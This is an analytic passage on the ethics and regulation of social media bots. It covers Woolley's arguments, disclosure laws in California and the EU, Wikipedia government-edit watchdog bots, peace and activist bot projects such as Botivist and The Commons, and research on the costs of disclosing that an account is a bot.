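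Woolley rejects self-regulation most plainly in his 2024 article with Inga Trauthig, his colleague at the University of Texas. Their team interviewed people building or using generative AI for US campaigns. Most said they followed unwritten rules, such as not spreading falsehoods and making it clear when voters were dealing with AI. Woolley and Trauthig argue that these rules cannot hold because they vary between groups, are hidden from outsiders and carry no penalty for breaking them. Many interviewees also felt they had to use the technology to keep up with competitors.

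None of the interviewees openly admitted to using generative AI for manipulation, though most worried that their opponents would. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the rules lack force, but weaker evidence of how often campaigns break them. An incident that same summer also suggests that the rules lack force, since they are unlikely to bind a platform's owner. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk, who owns X, shared an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice without the parody label its creator had used, apparently violating X's own policy.

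Woolley and Trauthig ask for federal rules, consistent penalties and cooperation between the agencies that oversee communications and elections. They would punish voter suppression, fraud, defamation and incitement, whichever tool a campaign uses, rather than ban generative AI from politics. Their legal proposal applies the view Woolley and Hwang took of bots in 2015. A Republican consultant in the study compared the issue to drunk driving, where the problem is the drunk driver rather than driving itself. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because number plates help identify drivers, while anonymity can hide the people it would penalise.

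The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) found that the United States still had no comprehensive legal framework for preventing AI-run bot farms, two years after the Justice Department disrupted one backed by the Kremlin. The same year, Menczer, a researcher at Indiana University, wrote that the Trump administration was trying to reduce regulation of AI and social media.

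### Disclosure in California and the European Union

Woolley and Trauthig also supported a federal bill that would require disclaimers on political communications substantially generated with AI. They wanted disclosure to also cover campaigns' use of AI to collect and analyse data. Existing disclosure laws are narrower. *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, a 2025 law review article, distinguishes rules for users of AI from rules for AI systems, and California and the European Union illustrate the difference.

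California's Senate Bill 1001, in force since 2019, forbids people from using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. In 2020 Woolley cited California's and Washington's moves against malicious bots as a reason for hope, and the law's focus on deceptive intent is consistent with his view that the tool is not to blame. But the law does not cover bots that harass journalists without trying to sell anything or influence votes. It also fits poorly with accounts that repeat a hashtag to influence a ranking program, since these may never address a person.

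The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For conversational bots, this duty covers more than California's law because it does not depend on an intent to deceive. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Many of the bots Woolley studied in 2016 did little more than repost and like, so the Act would probably not cover them.

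Neither law deals directly with false popularity. Woolley identifies two marks of good bots, openness and working alone, but legislators have addressed only openness.

### Responding to bots instead of detecting them

Henriksen and Wang question whether bot ethics should centre on identification. They accept that detection is important, but argue that people online will often have to respond before they can know whether they are dealing with a person or a program. One of their examples is Horse_ebooks, a Twitter account that thousands of people loved for its apparently random nonsense. It began as a bot, but from 2011 a BuzzFeed employee secretly wrote its posts by hand, and fans felt betrayed when they found out in 2013. A detector that looked only for bots posing as people would have missed this deception.

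Henriksen and Wang's alternative draws on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Donna Haraway. Derrida distinguished conditional hospitality, which admits strangers if they identify themselves and obey the house rules, from absolute hospitality, which requires neither. Henriksen and Wang see conditional hospitality in Twitter's application form and in the usual definition of a good bot as one that declares itself to be a bot. They take from Haraway the idea that responsibility means staying open to another's response, even when the response is unexpected and the other is not human.

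This approach has a serious limit as advice to people who encounter bots. A journalist threatened by a network of accounts has good reason to want to know who runs them, and no obligation to welcome them. Henriksen and Wang experimented with a single harmless bot, and they do not present their approach as a complete ethics. Disclosure also differs from the detection they criticise, because the maker, who knows what the account is, has to say so, and the reader does not have to guess.

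Henriksen and Wang's approach is more persuasive about makers. They quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's view that people who cannot control a technology are still involved in what becomes of it, which is close to what the 2016 group said about semi-autonomy. But most of the group's duties apply before a bot's release, and Henriksen and Wang's experience was mainly of what happened afterwards. They first checked their bot's activity more than two weeks after launching it, when it had already been greeting strangers in their name. Later they found it answering advertisements and other bots. When they returned to revive it after Twitter had stopped its replies, they found the program still running and searching for new uses of #hello.

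## How civic, artistic and watchdog bots have worked in practice

### Watching government edits to Wikipedia

Of the bots Woolley cites as beneficial, those that report government edits to Wikipedia are the best documented. Until late 2025, Wikipedia published the IP address of anyone who edited a page without logging in. The bots relied on these addresses, which often reveal which organisation's network an editor is using.

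In *Keeping Ottawa Honest*, Ford, Dubois and Puschmann (2016) explain that the bots read Wikipedia's live log of edits and compare each IP address with a list of addresses believed to belong to government offices. When a bot finds a match, it tweets the page title and the office's name, with a link to a comparison of the text before and after the edit.

Tom Scott, a British internet celebrity, made the first of these bots, @ParliamentEdits, in July 2014. According to The Wikipedian's *What Happened to CongressEdits?*, the British Parliament had only two known IP addresses, while the US Congress had thousands of possible ones. Ed Summers, then a software developer at the Library of Congress, wanted a similar bot for Congress. Summers recalls in *automating transparency* that he took some addresses from a Wikipedia article and asked civic-minded programmers on Twitter to check them. He launched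 @congressedits that month and released the code. Volunteers in other countries copied the idea, and Ford and colleagues counted at least 81 such bots by 2016.

Journalists soon used @congressedits to find stories. They learned from it that someone using a congressional computer had watered down Wikipedia's account of a Senate report on torture by the CIA. The Click's *The Brief, Wondrous Life of Congressedits, Bot and Journalist* describes another edit, in which someone called Edward Snowden an "American traitor". The bot had 64,000 followers by the time Twitter shut it down.

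The bot's effect on the people it monitored is less clear. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suspected that it gave office pranksters an audience. Daniel Schuman of Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for open government, thought it deterred staff from editing pages they had a stake in. Both may be right, since attention could encourage pranksters while deterring staff who want to polish an employer's biography, but neither had measured the effect.

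Better evidence comes from Canada, where a librarian named Nick Ruest ran a similar bot, @gccaedits. Ford and colleagues classified a random sample of 350 edits it had reported and compared them with 19 news articles about the bot. Most of the edits were simple and useful, but the articles concentrated on vandalism, partisan changes and time-wasting. Ford and colleagues concluded that the bots and the coverage together presented government editing as "negative by default".

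The number of government edits also fell over time. The bot may have discouraged civil servants from contributing, or they may have switched to methods it could not detect, which Ford and colleagues thought likely. Clarke and Dubois, in *The impact and ethics of Twitter Wikiedit bots*, later examined 800 of the edits to see whether they had public value. Civil servants had reason to be nervous, because managers responded to bad press with "draconian witch hunts" for the staff responsible, according to Clarke and Dubois (cited in Price 2020, *Canada*).

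These findings count against Woolley's hope, in his Quartz essay *Bots aren't just service tools*, that bots could be impartial. @gccaedits was accurate and did not single out embarrassing edits. The slant came from its maker's decision to watch only government offices and from what reporters chose to write about. Ford and colleagues add that people may trust such a bot more than a human account because it seems only to show what officials do. They cite Woolley and Howard among those who class these bots as good, and argue that researchers should question that label.

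### How @congressedits ended

In September 2018, during the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, someone used @congressedits to publish the phone numbers and home addresses of Republican senators. The person added them to Wikipedia from a congressional connection, and the bot tweeted them. Summers had earlier added screenshots of each edit to make scrutiny easier, so the bot's tweets could include text written by anonymous editors.

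Wikipedia's editors quickly removed the information, but the tweets had already spread. Twitter suspended the account, restored it when Summers appealed, and suspended it again when the same thing happened a second time. Police arrested a former Democratic staffer within days.

Summers was ready to give up until Schuman persuaded him that a filter might work, holding back any edit that contained something resembling a phone number or an email address. On GitHub's *Quarantine PII* page, Summers wrote that the filter's rules would have to stay secret so that people could not learn to evade them. If it failed, he would have to review every edit by hand or shut down the bot. He offered the filter in a new appeal to Twitter, which replied with a form letter making the suspension permanent. He did not restart the bot under another name because Twitter might have treated that as evasion and punished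 his other accounts.

@congressedits was openly automated and worked alone, like Woolley's other good bots, but it still did serious harm because, much as with Tay, strangers could decide what it published. Summers called the bot "largely just an experiment" and did not foresee this use of it, but the risk was foreseeable. The Wikipedian quotes another developer who had wondered when somebody would use the watchdog bots for a smear campaign.

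Twitter's decision is also open to criticism. Summers had identified the fault and proposed a specific fix, and the company gave no public reason for refusing it. Twitter also banned Imposter Buster, which Woolley had praised in Quartz for exposing accounts that imitated Jewish users.

Summers moved @congressedits to Mastodon, a smaller social network, where it had 382 followers in January 2019. The server that hosted it closed in March 2025. That November, Wikipedia removed the information all these bots relied on. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025), in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, report that the English edition now gives logged-out editors a temporary account name and no longer displays their IP addresses. Administrators and some other trusted users can still see the addresses, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Wikipedia's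 rules would not let them feed the addresses to a bot, however, because the policy prohibits publicly linking an IP address to a temporary account, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

The change protects the privacy of every logged-out editor, including many with stronger reasons for anonymity than a congressional aide has. The watchdog bots had worked only because Wikipedia published all of these editors' IP addresses.

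### Poems, pictures and moderation

Art bots have a simpler record because their makers promise less. In their 2020 chapter "Social bots for peace", published by Palgrave Macmillan in a book on peace education, Woolley and Kumleben describe bots that post random images from the collections of the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Museum of Modern Art. Followers see works they would never have looked for in a huge catalogue. Among the bots that write, Liam Cooke's Poem.exe generates new verses by building on *A Hundred Thousand Billion Poems*, Raymond Queneau's book of interchangeable lines. The N+7 bot replaces each noun in a text with the seventh noun after it in a dictionary, a literary game it has applied to Donald Trump's tweets, among other texts.

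Woolley and Kumleben use these bots to argue that automation need not deceive or harm anyone, and a few examples are enough to support that claim. They do not try to show how many people the bots reach or what followers gain from them.

Woolley has made bots himself. He and a colleague built the "data wonderland bot" for his 2015 workshop at Data & Society. In 2018 he and A. Hogan made @Futurepolitica1 for *The Future Starts Here*, an exhibition at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, and it later went on show at ArkDes, the Swedish centre for architecture and design in Stockholm. Woolley's CV lists it as "a political bot", presumably in the broader of his two senses of the term.

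The most widely used bot in the chapter is probably Reddit's AutoModerator, which removes spam and enforces rules in more than 9,500 communities. Unlike the others, it has power over what people may post. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) include Reddit's moderators among cases where people and machines cooperate. They find that bots in such systems can handle large volumes of work but also create new kinds of work for people.

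### Robots for Peace and The Commons

The two peace projects in the chapter came from Build Up, a non-profit that uses technology in peacebuilding. For the International Day of Peace in 2017, Build Up and the charity International Alert invited people to make Twitter bots to spread messages under the hashtag #peaceday. They called the project Robots for Peace and asked participants not to post spam and to identify their accounts as bots.

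Some participants ignored the second request. Woolley and Kumleben found at least two #peaceday bots that were not identified as bots. Because anyone could join, Build Up could not easily enforce its rules or measure what the bots achieved. The project also received little press attention.

The main problem was that Build Up wanted a "flock" of bots to repeat one hashtag, much as propagandists do. Better labelling would not have removed this problem, because a labelled post may still count towards a trend. Build Up recognised the danger, and one of its staff wrote of a fine line between amplifying a message and "manufacturing consensus", Woolley's term.

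Build Up's next project, The Commons, addressed political polarisation in the United States and used bots more sparingly. In *The Commons Evaluation Reports*, Build Up starts from the belief that most Americans do not actively drive polarisation. As the team explains in The New Modality's *How Do We Combat Polarization Online?*, it therefore avoided influencers and people at the political extremes. It looked instead for ordinary users who followed political conversations.

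Build Up's Twitter bots replied to people who used liberal or conservative hashtags and asked them about polarisation. When somebody responded positively, a human facilitator continued the conversation. The facilitators came from across the country and held varied political views. Build Up found that people were less likely to suspect spam if the facilitator wrote from a separate personal account, which also made it clear when a person had taken over from the bot.

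Half of the Twitter users who responded positively to a bot agreed to talk to a person. The proportion was lower on Facebook, where Build Up used targeted advertisements, but Woolley and Kumleben say that this still did better than other ways of approaching strangers. The Twitter figure leaves out everyone who ignored the bot or told it to go away, so it does not measure the share of people contacted who ended up in a conversation. Agreeing to talk also does not show that anyone became less polarised.

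Of Woolley's examples, The Commons still comes closest to the hope he expressed in Quartz that bots might bring together people from separate echo chambers. He had imagined the bots as "detached moderators", but Build Up used them only to make introductions and had people do the moderating.

### What Botivist tested

Woolley and Kumleben's other case, Botivist, has much fuller data. Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer (2015) built the system to recruit volunteers for activists through Twitter bots, and tested it in Spanish on the subjects of corruption and impunity. Mexican activists helped write the messages. The system searched for people who had just tweeted one of those words, randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of appeal, and addressed them in groups of three.

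Every appeal included a plain request, such as "Could we collaborate to brainstorm solutions to the problem of corruption?" One group of accounts sent only this request, while the others added a line about what people stood to gain, what they stood to lose, or solidarity. Each appeal went to 94 groups, totaling 282 people.

| Appeal | Added line | People who replied | Repliers who stayed on topic |
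|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 94 (33%) | 94% |
| Loss | "If not, our cities might suffer!" | 31 (11%) | 74% |
| Gain | "We might improve our cities!" | 27 (10%) | 89% |
| Solidarity | "One for all, all for one!" | 23 (8%) | 82% |

The direct appeal drew the most replies. The response rate of over 30% that Woolley and Kumleben report is for that appeal alone. Across all four appeals, about 16% of the people addressed replied. Solidarity messages got the fewest replies but the most retweets and likes, so they might suit activists who want reach more than recruits.

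The people who replied had used many more activist hashtags in their earlier tweets than those who stayed silent, so they were not representative of Twitter users. Savage and colleagues counted a reply as relevant if it discussed the problem or proposed a solution, but did not check whether anyone later acted on a proposal. Botivist started conversations among people who were already interested, which is useful to an activist group but a much smaller achievement than reducing corruption.

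Some people objected to the bots because they were bots. One wrote, "I can't collaborate with bots. I have a cultural bias." Such complaints were most common in response to the loss appeal, where over 60% of the off-topic replies used the word "bot". Savage and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of a bot that seems to have an agenda, though they would tolerate or even respect a person with one.

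Woolley and Kumleben conclude that users dislike bots that act "too human", and that the most ethical strategies for automated activism are also the most effective. The Botivist trial cannot support either claim. All of its accounts said in their profiles that they were bots and used a picture of one, so Savage and colleagues never compared a labelled bot with a disguised one. The slogans added to some requests did not make the accounts seem more human. The trial shows that openly labelled bots get more replies to plain requests than to requests with slogans attached.

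### The price of disclosure

Other experiments suggest that disclosing that a bot is automated can make it less effective. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that revealing a bot's identity made people cooperate with it less, even though the bot behaved cooperatively. They called this a trade-off between transparency and efficiency.

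Tsvetkova and colleagues report a similar pattern in groups. In one experiment, a few undercover bots that always cooperated led people to cooperate more, especially when the bots were spread widely through the network. In another, groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of only people. Elsewhere, however, several covert bots failed to increase cooperation, while a single openly identified bot succeeded by suggesting that people form links with cooperators and cut links with people who took advantage of others.

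These are mostly games with set rules and small stakes, unlike a request to discuss corruption. They also tend to end before participants can find out that they were deceived and stop trusting the next account. Even so, they show that ethics and effectiveness can conflict, which weakens Woolley and Kumleben's reassurance. A maker who discloses only because it works has a reason to stop once disguise works better. The duty to disclose still holds, because if people have a right to know that an account is automated, they have it even when knowing makes them less cooperative.

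Woolley welcomed disguised research bots in an essay for Quartz, but his later 2020 chapter warns peace educators against deception. The chapter also cites Kevin Munger's experiment as evidence that bots can intervene against racist speech, but omits the Quartz essay's acknowledgement that Munger ran his accounts by hand. The experiment could not show whether an openly automated account would have had less influence than Munger's disguised ones.

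The argument for disguised research bots can lead to studies like one by University of Zurich researchers, who spent several months posting AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators, who had not agreed to the study and whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, made it public in April 2025. The researchers defended the study by saying it was important for society to know how persuasive AI can be, but after protests they decided not to publish their results.

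The users had come to reason with other people, and some answered invented accounts of trauma as if they were real. Knowing how well AI persuades people could help to protect them, but that benefit to society does not make up for what happened to these users, and the researchers could have recruited volunteers who knew they might encounter AI. The same objection applies on a smaller scale to the "virtual confederates" Woolley welcomed in Quartz.

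### Bots against bots, and bots in a mixed population

In January 2020 MIT Technology Review ran an excerpt from Woolley's book *The Reality Game* under the title "We are fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI. That's a mistake." In their chapter published the same year, Woolley and Kumleben propose "adversarial peace bots" that would seek out propaganda bots and rebut them. The two positions are compatible if bots only help people respond, as they did in The Commons. A bot that argues with other bots on its own is much harder to reconcile with the excerpt's title, and would add automated posts to a conversation that already has too many.

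*The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, gives some support to both sides. Using data from several platforms, Ng argues that researchers wrongly treat bots as uniformly malicious. She finds that bots and people use similar amounts of moral and emotional language, and that bots gain influence mainly by acting together. This fits Woolley's contrast between bots that work alone and the networks that propagandists run, and suggests that the wording of a single post is a poor guide to whether an account is harmful.

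Ng also simulated a network in which "bad" bots spread false information while some bots corrected falsehoods and others were simply "good". Both the correction bots and the good bots delayed the point at which most of the simulated people had turned bad. Adding more correction bots brought diminishing returns, while the benefit of adding good bots kept rising almost in proportion to their number.

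The simulation supports Woolley's claim that automation is not harmful in itself, though only among simulated people whose responses follow the rules of Ng's model. It also raises a difficulty for him, because if good bots do more good in large numbers, their makers have a reason to build the kind of crowd that made Robots for Peace look like a propaganda campaign. Labels would show readers that the accounts were automated, but a hundred labelled bots could still make a view look more common than it is, or leave less room for people to speak.

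Experiments cited in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* give a further reason to doubt that automation is entirely neutral. In these experiments, delegating a task to a machine made dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human stand-in would refuse. Woolley's idea of the bot as a proxy emphasises how much of the maker's intention the bot carries, but the bots he studied could not object to that intention as a human proxy can.
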